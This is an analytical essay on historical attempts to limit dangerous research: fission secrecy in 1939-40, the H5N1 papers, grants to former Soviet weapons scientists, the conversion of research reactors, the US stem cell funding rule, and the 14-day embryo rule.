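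At the end of March Szilard and Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, which would record who made each discovery first but delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that it would work but went along.

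Joliot-Curie refused, calling the proposal reasonable but too late because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. This was partly a misunderstanding, since that group had seen only the few neutrons that emerge seconds after fission, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. The French also refused because they disliked secrecy, thought a bomb was many years away if it was possible at all, and needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. And they doubted that everyone would keep an agreement that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. Weart suggests that the agreement might have seemed more plausible to them if it had come from Fermi or Bohr.

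In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany, physicists and chemists wrote two separate letters to the authorities. The paper therefore helped start official research in both countries, although the Columbia group had a similar measurement and somebody would probably have published one before long.

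### The committee of 1940

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939. Most American physicists kept publishing. Szilard withheld his paper on reactor design and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his thesis. The US government's uranium committee would not impose rules. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

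That spring Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that reactors could produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley scientists who had observed the first step of the process without noticing its connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

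By then, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had found a way to organise the censorship. He asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, dates this proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the start of June. The committee circulated papers by mail, released the harmless ones and withheld the others. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note acknowledging the authors' public spirit.

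Within weeks the committee controlled what American journals published about fission. It had no legal power, but it needed only a few editors to cooperate, and the fall of France had changed many minds. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure.

### Did secrecy send Germany towards heavy water?

The most famous of the withheld results concerned moderators, materials that slow neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fission releases fast neutrons, but slow ones are much better at splitting natural uranium. The two main candidates for a moderator were heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen and was very scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon.

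In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's neutron absorption and found that it was very low. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi "really lost his temper", Szilard recalled, but agreed after George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, asked him too. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested German graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that carbon was unsuitable. The German project chose heavy water and never obtained enough. Weart argues that publishing Fermi's value might have changed the course of the war.

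Park, Herzele and Koeth reject this story in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024), where they recalculate the wartime measurements with modern data. The table gives the absorption in millibarns, a unit for the target area each nucleus presents to a neutron. The last column gives the amount of boron that would absorb as many neutrons as the impurities do.

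| Material | Wartime figure | Corrected figure | Impurities, parts per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, tested by Bothe | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary American graphite (AGX) | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer graphite, made with purer coke | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT graphite, made for the first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 7.5 (Bothe), 4.9 (American, 1942) | 3.2 | 0 |

Boron absorbs neutrons roughly 200,000 times as strongly as carbon, so even a few parts per million of boron in graphite matter. Bothe tried to allow for impurities by burning some graphite and testing the ash, but much of the boron had escaped during burning. He therefore attributed some of the boron's absorption to the carbon. His figure for carbon's absorption was 7.5 ± 1. Another German physicist, Karl-Heinz Höcker, had calculated that a chain reaction could grow only if the figure was below 7.8.

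The best argument for the popular story is that Fermi's figure would have exposed this error. Fermi had measured 3.0 for carbon, which matched the prediction of Werner Heisenberg, the project's best-known physicist. The two figures together would have given Bothe good reason to look harder for impurities.

But the Germans found the boron anyway. Wilhelm Hanle of Göttingen detected it in Siemens graphite in April 1941, three months after Bothe's test. The German army therefore knew that impurities were part of the problem when it rejected graphite. In its February 1942 report on the project, it mentioned the boron but judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible.

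Park and colleagues think this was a reasonable decision. Siemens had made its best graphite from American petroleum coke, but the imports stopped in January 1940. Coke was also essential for steel, and Hitler told his advisers that the war would be lost if a coke shortage kept steel output below plan. The army wanted only research that would produce something useful in the foreseeable future. Gottstein (2016) similarly argues that German bomb work ended because it was expensive, slow and useless for winning the war.

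The Americans also nearly gave up on graphite. Fermi's low figure was probably the result of experimental errors, and a repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9. Unusually pure coke from an oil company in Pennsylvania rescued the project. In May 1942, a test with graphite made from this coke reached a multiplication factor (k) of 0.995. The government then gave the work its highest production priority, and manufacturers made still purer graphite for the first reactor, which started in December. A German physicist who had read Fermi's paper would still have needed similarly pure coke and a high production priority from the government.

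The shortage helps explain the German decision of 1942, but it might have mattered less if Fermi had published in the spring of 1940, because the Germans would have had more than a year and a half to look for better material before the army's review. A Siemens manager claimed after the war that the company could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940, but the Americans wanted about 250 tons for their large experiment. Secrecy may have deprived the Germans of a useful hint, but it probably did not decide which moderator they used.

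### What Flerov noticed in the journals

Soviet physicists had learned a great deal from foreign journals before the withholding of results began. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) proposed work on atomic energy for military purposes, relying on research papers published mostly abroad.

Georgy Flerov, a young physicist serving in the Soviet air force, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new work on nuclear physics and concluded, correctly, that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, according to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books.

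Flerov's reasoning was sound. Suppose he had started with a 10 per cent belief in a secret American project, which would certainly have stopped publication, and saw only a 5 per cent chance that the papers would stop for some other reason. The silence should then have raised his estimate to 69 per cent. The fame of the scientists who had stopped publishing would have made an innocent explanation even less likely. In 1940 Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak had also discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. The lack of any American response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were working on a bomb, according to a remark by Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet project's leader, Igor Kurchatov, quoted by JF Ptak Science Books.

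The effect of Flerov's letter is less certain. *Georgy Flerov*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, says it is unclear whether Stalin saw it. Boris Dyakov (2013), in a history of the Ioffe Institute's part in the Soviet atomic project, reports that another of Flerov's letters reached the government's representative for science. But by October 1941 Soviet intelligence already had a British report on the military use of atomic energy. The spy reports would probably have revived the Soviet project without Flerov, and serious work began only in 1943.

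Flerov inferred from the silence that a project existed, but he could not tell which methods worked. Spies later supplied much of that information, including a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord sees this as a warning to AI developers. He argues that rivals would stay close behind even a project with wartime security, so the leader should not put off safety research in the hope of having time for it at the end.

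Breit's committee could have made the gap less obvious by having well-known physicists keep publishing on harmless subjects. It did release harmless papers, but evidently too few to fool an attentive reader.

### The H5N1 papers

The next dispute began when the two H5N1 papers were already finished. On 12 October 2011, couriers started delivering the manuscripts to eight members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government. The members had to destroy their copies after reading them. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, the rest of the 22 voting members soon joined the review, and the board deliberated for five and a half weeks.

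In December the board recommended publishing the papers without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. *The NSABB Recommendations*, a commentary on the decision, explains that the board thought the possible harm outweighed the benefits. The board feared bioterrorism and an accidental release, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). Removing details could reduce the risk of accidents only by keeping other laboratories from making the virus, since the two original teams already had it.

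*Nature* and *Science* agreed in principle to cut details from the papers. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that they did so on the condition that the US government set up a way to give the full details to people who needed them for research or public health.

This was difficult to arrange. Somebody would have had to decide which scientists and officials around the world qualified, including those in countries where the virus was spreading, and then stop them from passing the details on. If a hundred people received the full papers and each had a 1 per cent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be 63 per cent. A shorter list would be safer but would leave out more of the people watching for dangerous changes in the virus.

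Export law was another problem, because American rules generally exempt published research from licensing but not details that a journal has agreed to withhold. The Dutch government was investigating whether it could use its own export controls to block Fouchier's paper altogether, according to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) advised publishing both papers in full, and the NSABB's chair, Paul Keim, was reportedly "disappointed". The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions and reversed its recommendation. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives two main reasons. The board no longer thought the papers would immediately enable anyone to misuse the research, and new evidence suggested that knowing about specific mutations could help countries prepare for a pandemic.

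Kawaoka believed that the board had come to understand the benefits better. He told Scientific American (*Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*) that his team had explained how few mutations separated a key protein in circulating viruses from one that allowed spread between ferrets. The small number was a good reason to tell health officials which changes to look for, but it could equally have been a reason for secrecy, since a short list of mutations is easier to copy. The board's reversal therefore depended on judging that health officials would gain more from the list than an attacker would.

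The lack of a system for limited sharing may have mattered as much as the new evidence. Without such a system, redacting the papers would have kept the details from health officials as well as possible attackers. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

### When can silence work?

In early 1939 only the groups in Paris and New York were doing the crucial experiment on fission neutrons, so the result could have stayed private for a while if both had chosen to withhold it. Szilard needed an agreement before either group published, but he could not get the Americans to agree until both groups had their results. By the time he had a firm proposal to send to Paris, the first French paper was out.

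Credit is another obstacle, because a scientist who withholds a discovery may lose credit for it to someone who publishes. Recording the date of each paper solves part of the problem. Szilard also proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, since they still had reputations to make.

Withholding also gains more time when a result is hard to reproduce. Once physicists knew that fission released neutrons, they could measure them with a strong neutron source and some ingenuity. Any theorist who had read the published papers could have made Turner's prediction about plutonium. Nuclear-grade graphite was a better secret, because a rival needed the right coke and a large industrial effort as well as the knowledge. The H5N1 experiments were somewhere in between, because they required specialised laboratories, but other researchers had already learned from the announcement that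 the virus could spread between ferrets that the work was possible.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The German army distributed reports on a need-to-know basis, and Bothe apparently never learned directly of Hanle's boron measurements. Bothe and the Americans relied on an inaccurate 1935 figure for how carbon scatters neutrons, which made their absorption figures about 20 per cent wrong. Open publication would have let each side see that its results did not match the other's, though it might not have led to a correction of the 1935 figure during the war.

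Keeping the carbon result secret was supposed to mislead Germany, but it also kept the result from friendly scientists and may have misled the British. According to Weart, they followed French refugees in preferring heavy water and considered carbon an unlikely choice.

Hatz reports that Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue secrecy can damage decision-making inside an organisation and the trust that cooperation requires. They say excessive secrecy was one reason support faded for the 1946 Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. Grace, who wrote the Asilomar case study, judged Szilard's efforts a limited or ambiguous success at best, though they probably led to later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their work.

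For dangerous pathogens, researchers working on protection often need the same details an attacker would need. Laboratories that monitor bird flu cannot look for a mutation they don't know about. Outsiders also need the details to judge how great the danger is. Fouchier's virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air, but many people believed during the H5N1 dispute that it had. The editor of *Science* promised that the revised paper would correct this misunderstanding.

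## Can money or a safer method draw researchers away from dangerous work?

Researchers who withhold results lose credit for them, so Szilard wanted to pay young physicists who gave up publications. Governments have since made similar offers on a much larger scale. They paid Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, and they developed a safer fuel for research reactors. In 2001 the United States also offered grants for work on some embryonic stem cells but not others. It did so for ethical rather than safety reasons, but the case is useful because economists measured how scientists responded.

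### Grants for weapons scientists

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its weapons laboratories ran short of money. State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a 2004 talk. In a survey of eight Russian cities that built nuclear weapons or missiles, reported by the broadcaster RFE/RL, 62 per cent of workers in the weapons enterprises earned less than $50 a month. More than half of the scientists said they had to take a second job.

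Western governments feared that these people would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea, and at least one tried to find a buyer. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the Biopreparat laboratory at Obolensk, wrote in his memoirs that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* recounts that he made a similar offer the next year to the president of Kalmykia, a Russian republic, and apparently got no response.

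In November 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. According to ISTC (2022), its purpose was to give former weapons scientists "sustainable, peaceful employment". Scientists proposed civilian projects, and the foreign governments chose which ones to fund. The grants helped pay salaries and let people from once-secret laboratories work with foreign colleagues.

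The Center was cheap by the standards of weapons policy. ISTC says it has supported more than 4,700 projects and 85,000 scientists with $1.5 billion in funding over three decades. That comes to about $17,600 per scientist, including equipment and later projects outside the former Soviet Union, or about 29 years' pay for someone earning $50 a month.

### What 600 scientists said they would do

For a decade nobody knew whether the grants reduced the danger. Theodore Gerber and Deborah Ball complained in PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* that they had seen no evidence that such programmes worked. The paper presented their own survey of more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied without success and 38 per cent had never applied. Ball believed it was the first study to compare programme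 participants systematically with other scientists.

Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, reported that one-fifth of the scientists would consider working in a "rogue" state (Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea). In the talk, Ball gave the overall figure as 21 per cent, with 12 per cent among scientists who had received Western grants and 25 per cent among those who had not. The two groups were the same size, so the overall figure should be 18.5 per cent, and the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. Even so, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a 13-point gap between two groups of about 300.

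Western grants also seemed to matter more than Russian ones, since scientists with Western grants were less willing to go than those with only Russian grants. Ball concluded that "the programs work". Older scientists, women and people living near Moscow were also less willing to go, while experience of weapons research made no difference.

The survey is weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests, because the grants did not go to scientists at random. A physicist who could win a Western grant probably had better contacts and prospects than one who never applied, and so less reason to consider North Korea. The unsuccessful applicants would make a fairer comparison, but Ball combined them with the scientists who had never applied. There were also only about 70 unsuccessful applicants, so a figure of 25 per cent for that group would have had a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

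It is also much easier to tell a researcher that you would consider a job than to take it. Moving to Pyongyang meant finding a buyer for one's skills, leaving or uprooting one's family, and getting past the security services, since Russia restricted foreign travel by people who knew state secrets. Many who said yes would never have gone, and some may have guessed that a worrying answer would help keep Western money coming. Others may have said no to hide their plans. The State Department paid for the survey from the same budget that the survey was meant to evaluate.

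The survey also missed some of the most worrying scientists, because the atomic energy ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes. And experts could pass on their knowledge without leaving Russia. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a shift from emigration to training foreign specialists at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998, citing national security, the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg.

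Records of what scientists did would be better evidence, but they are patchy. The National Academies' *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) reports that few Russian weapons specialists had sold secrets by 2000, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories. About 300 former Biopreparat scientists had emigrated, and nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want biological weapons. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) discusses an allegation that a man who had spent three decades at a leading Soviet weapons institute helped Iran's nuclear programme. He denies it and says his work at the institute was unrelated to nuclear weapons.

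The small number of known sales could mean that the grants worked, that few scientists wanted to go abroad, or that most found ordinary jobs in the new Russian economy at no cost to Western governments. The grants probably kept some people at home through the worst years, but nobody knows how many. A handful of experts might be enough to build some weapons, so halving the number willing to go might not halve the danger.

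### Who benefited, and what became of the Center

Money for scientists also helped the institutes that employed them. One critic told the Lincoln Daily News (2011) that the programme had probably undone any good it did by "supporting these institutes, which are weapons institutes". A defender answered that Russian laboratories threatened the United States far less than those of Iran and North Korea, because "we're not on the verge of war". That answer has looked much weaker since Russia invaded Ukraine. Adriaan van der Meer, the Center's director, made a better case when he credited it with building a civilian research community almost from scratch in a country where 85 per cent of scientists had once worked in military laboratories.

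Funders also had difficulty checking who received the money. From 1994, the US Department of Energy ran a related programme to help weapons scientists move into commercial work. Digges (2008) reports that congressional auditors found many recipients were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. In those cases, the programme helped Russia and Ukraine train new scientists in the field.

As its economy grew, Russia came to regard the Center as obsolete, according to The Moscow Times (2011). Russia announced its withdrawal by presidential decree in August 2010, and ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement* records that the Moscow office stopped work in July 2015. The Center moved to Astana, in Kazakhstan, and now works worldwide to prevent the spread of knowledge and materials for weapons of mass destruction. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States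 to leave a sister organisation, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), does not mention the Center in Astana.

### A safer fuel for research reactors

Research reactors make neutrons for experiments and for producing medical isotopes. Many ran on highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20 per cent of the atoms are uranium-235, the kind that fissions easily. A thief or a government could use the most enriched fuel in a bomb. Much of it was kept in small, poorly funded civilian facilities with weaker security than military sites.

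The United States had helped create this problem. In 1955 it offered other countries reactors with fuel enriched to 20 per cent, but in 1958 it began exporting more highly enriched fuel, mainly to improve the reactors' performance. In 1978 it started a programme to phase out those exports by converting the reactors to low-enriched fuel. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) describes what happened next.

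The enrichment target was just under 20 per cent because reactors running on much less enriched uranium make more plutonium, which can also be used in weapons. A large reactor running on natural uranium makes enough plutonium each year for at least one weapon, though its fresh fuel is harmless. A reactor running on weapons-grade uranium makes very little plutonium, but its fresh fuel is itself weapons material. Fuel enriched to about 20 per cent is the least useful to a bomb-maker when both the fresh fuel and the plutonium are considered.

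Operators could not simply order less enriched fuel. A core that needs one kilogram of uranium-235 requires about 1.1 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 per cent, or about 5.1 kilograms enriched to 19.75 per cent. Rebuilding the core to hold nearly five times as much uranium would be expensive and usually make the reactor worse. Engineers therefore had to fit more uranium into fuel of the same size, then show that it would survive years in a reactor. A denser fuel made from a uranium-silicon compound became available in the late 1980s and was good enough for many reactors.

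The United States combined this new fuel with pressure and help. A 1992 law allowed exports of highly enriched fuel only if the reactor could not yet use low-enriched fuel and the operator promised to switch when it could. From 1996 the government also took back American fuel from abroad, which gave operators a way to get rid of spent fuel. By the end of 2014 this scheme had removed 1,264 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. All the reactors of the two main types in the scheme had converted or planned to convert before it ended.

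Russia weakened the pressure by remaining a second supplier, selling weapons-grade fuel to some customers even though it had its own programme to convert the reactors it exported. Germany built a reactor near Munich to use such fuel, despite American objections, and bought the fuel from Russia.

### How many reactors converted

The International Atomic Energy Agency counted 71 research reactors that had been converted, 28 that had closed and 72 that still used highly enriched fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors*. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American programme, has since counted its 111th conversion or closure, at Kyoto University in Japan.

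Conversions are a better measure of the programme than this total. The National Academies committee found that very few reactors closed because of the effort to remove highly enriched fuel. Most closed because they were obsolete (computer simulations had replaced some of them), had no remaining purpose, or cost too much to run. The programme recorded 18 conversions and 6 closures between 2004 and 2008, then 9 conversions and 17 closures between 2009 and 2014, so the combined total kept rising while conversions slowed.

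Even after a reactor was converted, the danger could remain for years. The programme counted a reactor as converted once it held a single low-enriched fuel assembly. The University of Michigan's reactor, for example, counted as converted in 1981, but its old spent fuel stayed on the site until October 1987.

The goal also kept getting harder to reach, partly because the United States added reactors to the list and the next fuel proved much more difficult to make.

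| Year of estimate | Reactors to convert or close | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 105 | 2014 |
| 2009 | 129 | 2018 |
| 2012 | 200 | 2025 |
| 2014 | 200 | 2035 |

The most powerful reactors need still denser fuel. Engineers chose a uranium-molybdenum alloy and expected to have it ready by 2011, but samples failed unexpectedly in tests and the fuel was hard to manufacture. Six American reactors were waiting for it, including those at MIT and the national laboratories in Oak Ridge and Idaho. The last was due to convert in 2032, according to Physics Today's *Reactor conversions need time not more money*, which lists Belgium's BR2 and the Institut Laue-Langevin in France as the other remaining users of highly enriched American fuel. The US government, which had asked everyone else to convert, was therefore among the slowest to finish, although for a technical reason.

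Other reactors stayed on the old fuel mainly because of politics. Russia had many of them and gave conversion a lower priority than the United States did. Studies had shown that most of the Russian reactors they examined could convert, but only one had done so by 2014, and plans for four more stopped as relations worsened. North Korea would not discuss conversion. Cooperation continues elsewhere. Kazakh and American specialists met in January 2026 to plan the conversion of Kazakhstan's IGR reactor, for which the Kazakh side had already made experimental fuel, according to the National Nuclear Center of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *Advances in IGR Reactor Conversion Program* (2026).

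How much the programme reduces the danger depends on who might want a bomb. A terrorist group that stole low-enriched fuel could not make a nuclear explosive from it without an enrichment plant. A country with such a plant could enrich the fuel further quite quickly, so conversion protects much better against theft than against a determined government. Military stocks of highly enriched uranium are also about twenty times as large as civilian ones, but the civilian stock was probably easier to steal from, and the programme permanently removed some of it.

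### The American stem cell rule

In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. The cells could lead to new treatments and help scientists study early development, but obtaining them destroyed an embryo. Thomson did the work with money from a company, Geron, because he could not use federal funds for it.

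In August 2001 President Bush announced a compromise under which the federal government would pay for research on existing lines of embryonic stem cells, but not for creating or studying new ones. It did not restrict private or state funding. The policy was looser than the previous one, since it led to the first federal grants for this research, but stricter than scientists had expected a year earlier, when NIH was inviting applications under more generous guidelines.

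The approved lines were a poor substitute for new ones. Most had been grown on mouse cells, and the contamination made them unsuitable for treating people. A laboratory that also used new lines had to keep that work physically separate from federally funded work. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said he was limiting his effort in the field because the arrangements took so much time and money.

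Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured how much the rule reduced research. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the rule, counted the later papers that cited them as a sign of how much new work built on each discovery, and compared American papers with foreign ones. Because the American share of science was falling anyway, they made the same comparison for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that biologists also discovered in 1998 and that no such rule affected. If the American share fell by a tenth in both fields, for example, they would attribute none of the fall to the stem cell rule.

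American output in 2002 and 2003 was 59 per cent lower than this comparison predicted. Between 2004 and 2007 it was 29 per cent lower, and in 2007 alone the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. The 25 leading research universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other American institutions recovered only in part. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards.

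Furman and colleagues think the leading universities recovered by finding other funding. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. State governments also provided money, but the first to fund research projects, New Jersey, did so only in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

American output had already fallen by 51 per cent in 2001. Papers usually appear six months to a year after a project begins, so a decision announced in August could hardly have caused most of that fall. Furman and colleagues attribute it to uncertainty after the 2000 election. That is possible, but some of the early gap may have been unrelated to policy. Only five of the 16 original papers came from American laboratories, compared with nearly three-quarters of the papers on RNA interference, and foreign groups may have been better placed to build on their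 own work.

### A second study found no overall loss

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010. The American share was 34 per cent, the same as the American share of papers on RNA interference. They concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research.

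The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers from the first five years after Thomson's discovery. Even if the policy had prevented half the American papers in those years, the total for the whole decade would hardly have changed. Furman and colleagues detected a delay at the start, and Vakili and colleagues showed that it made little difference to the total by 2010. A delay of a few years could still matter a lot if the aim were to allow time to put a safety measure in place.

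The research did move. From about 2007, output rose sharply in states that had begun funding the work early and fell in states that never funded it. California produced 30 per cent of American papers and Massachusetts 12 per cent. Almost 30 per cent of American papers had foreign co-authors, and the American researchers strongly favoured partners from countries with permissive rules. Some researchers in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance had given them an opportunity.

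The rule had the most effect on the work it targeted, the creation of new cell lines. Vakili and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Moon and Cho, who found that the United States' share of this work was about 6 per cent lower than its performance in the field as a whole would suggest. That is a small effect, given that the rule denied new lines all federal money.

Stricter laws in other countries seem to have held back national research much more than the American funding rule did. Vakili and colleagues identified ten countries with tight limits, including Germany, Italy and Japan. Together they produced 11 per cent of papers on human embryonic stem cells, but 28 per cent of other stem cell papers over the same years. Scientists elsewhere carried on, and countries with permissive rules produced 54 per cent of the embryonic stem cell papers and 43 per cent of the others. Public attitudes may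 explain part of the difference.

### Reprogrammed cells

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group at Kyoto University found a way to make cells that behaved much like embryonic stem cells without using embryos. They did it by adding four genes to ordinary mouse cells. The next year Yamanaka's group and Thomson's each did the same with human cells. An ordinary laboratory could use the method. Unlike work with embryos, it also let scientists start with a patient's own skin and grow nerve or heart cells with that patient's genes.

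Reprogrammed cells soon became the usual choice for studying inherited diseases, but biologists still needed embryonic cells, both as the standard for judging whether reprogramming had worked and because the early methods left inserted genes in the reprogrammed cells, one of which can promote cancer. In April 2025, two teams reported early trials of transplanted nerve cells for Parkinson's disease, one using nerve cells grown from embryonic stem cells and the other, in Kyoto, using nerve cells grown from reprogrammed cells.

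The publication counts also suggest that any replacement of embryonic cells was slow, because American work on them kept growing to the end of the decade. The decline in states without their own funding began at about the time human reprogramming arrived, so some scientists there may have switched methods. Vakili and colleagues attribute the pattern to state money and did not test whether scientists had switched.

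Yamanaka's discovery does not show that the 2001 American funding rule produced a substitute for embryos, because he worked in Japan with Japanese funding, and Japan had strict rules of its own. He has recalled looking at an embryo through a microscope at a friend's clinic, thinking of his daughters and wanting to find another way. His account supports the broader claim that moral objections to using embryos made a substitute more attractive to scientists.

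The discovery also depended on the research it partly replaced. Yamanaka's group began with 24 genes, chosen largely because they seemed important in embryonic stem cells, and narrowed them to four through testing. Most of the knowledge behind that choice came from mice, which the American rule did not cover. But making human cells this way required knowing how to grow and recognise human embryonic stem cells, which Thomson's laboratory had learned from embryos. A complete worldwide ban in 1998 might have delayed the safer method as well, consistent with Bostrom's image of technologies joined by elastic bands.

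### Why some alternatives lasted

Each programme had a different answer to the researcher who preferred the old work.

| Case | Was the alternative as good? | Who paid? | Was the old route closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons scientists | Often better paid, but temporary | Mostly foreign governments | No, Russia kept its weapons institutes |
| Reactor fuel | Yes for many reactors, not yet for the most powerful | Mainly the US government for new fuel | Partly, since Russia still sold the old fuel |
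| Stem cells from 2001 | No, the approved lines were worse | The federal government for approved lines, donors and states for the rest | Only to federal money |

The reactor programme had the most lasting effect because operators needed fuel that few governments could supply. The United States could refuse to sell them the old fuel, but only after offering a replacement that worked. Even American operators kept the old fuel where the new one was not good enough, as at Oak Ridge. Users who need the most capable AI systems could resist safer designs in the same way.

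The 2001 stem cell rule limited federal funding to inferior cell lines but left work on better ones legal, so scientists who could raise other money used the better lines. The rule mostly burdened those who could not. If the research had been dangerous, the rule would have left it to the best-equipped laboratories, which were also the most likely to make rapid progress.

Grants can draw researchers away from dangerous work that remains possible, but only while somebody keeps paying. A scientist whose civilian project ends may still know how to build a weapon and may still work at the same institute. A converted reactor needs no further payment to stay converted, and its operator would have to find a new supplier to switch back. Similarly, the stem cell restriction had made scientists want reprogrammed cells, but laboratories kept using them after President Obama lifted it in March 2009 because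 they could make the cells from their own patients.

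## Does a field keep to limits it sets for itself?

The American stem cell rule limited only what the federal government would pay for, so scientists with other money could ignore it. An older limit applies regardless of who pays. In most countries that allow embryo research, scientists may grow a human embryo in the laboratory for up to 14 days and must then destroy it. Scientists have since set similar limits against making genetically edited babies and building organisms from mirror-image molecules. No published study reports an embryo grown past 14 days. But one scientist made edited babies three years after leaders of his field had called doing so irresponsible. The limit on mirror organisms has not been tested, because nobody can build one yet.

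### Why the limit is a number

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in Britain in 1978. IVF produced spare embryos, and people disagreed about whether scientists should experiment on them. An American government board proposed a 14-day limit in 1979. Embryos were still hard to keep alive in the laboratory, and *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* notes that two weeks seemed more than enough time for research.

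Britain set up its own committee in 1982, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Cavaliere (2017), in *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, describes a debate between people who wanted no embryo research and people who wanted to allow it for as long as embryos could survive. The committee heard from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public. It considered setting the limit at day 5, when the embryo starts to implant in the womb, or day 11, when implantation ends.

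Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist on the committee, suggested day 14 instead. At about that time a groove called the primitive streak appears, and the cells begin to arrange themselves into the layers that form the body. This is also the last point when an embryo can split into twins, so McLaren saw it as the stage when an individual begins. Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, dates the committee's decision to 9 November 1983.

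A limit in days is easier to enforce than one based on the streak alone. Warnock said that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records", according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026). An inspector only has to compare the date of fertilisation with the date the experiment ended. Under the 1990 Act that followed the Warnock report, research must stop at 14 days or when the streak appears, whichever comes first. Scientists need a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), and anyone who breaks the limit can go to prison for up to ten years.

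Both sides called the limit arbitrary, since an embryo hardly changes in moral importance between day 13 and day 15. Three members of the committee refused to endorse its recommendations on embryo research. Cavaliere thinks calling the limit arbitrary misses the point, because the committee wanted a rule that people with incompatible beliefs could live with and never claimed to have found the moment when an embryo becomes a person.

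### A limit that nobody could reach

When Parliament passed the Act, scientists could not keep embryos alive for more than five or six days, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025). The rule therefore did not prevent any research they were then able to do. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, suggests that the rule may only have been "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept".

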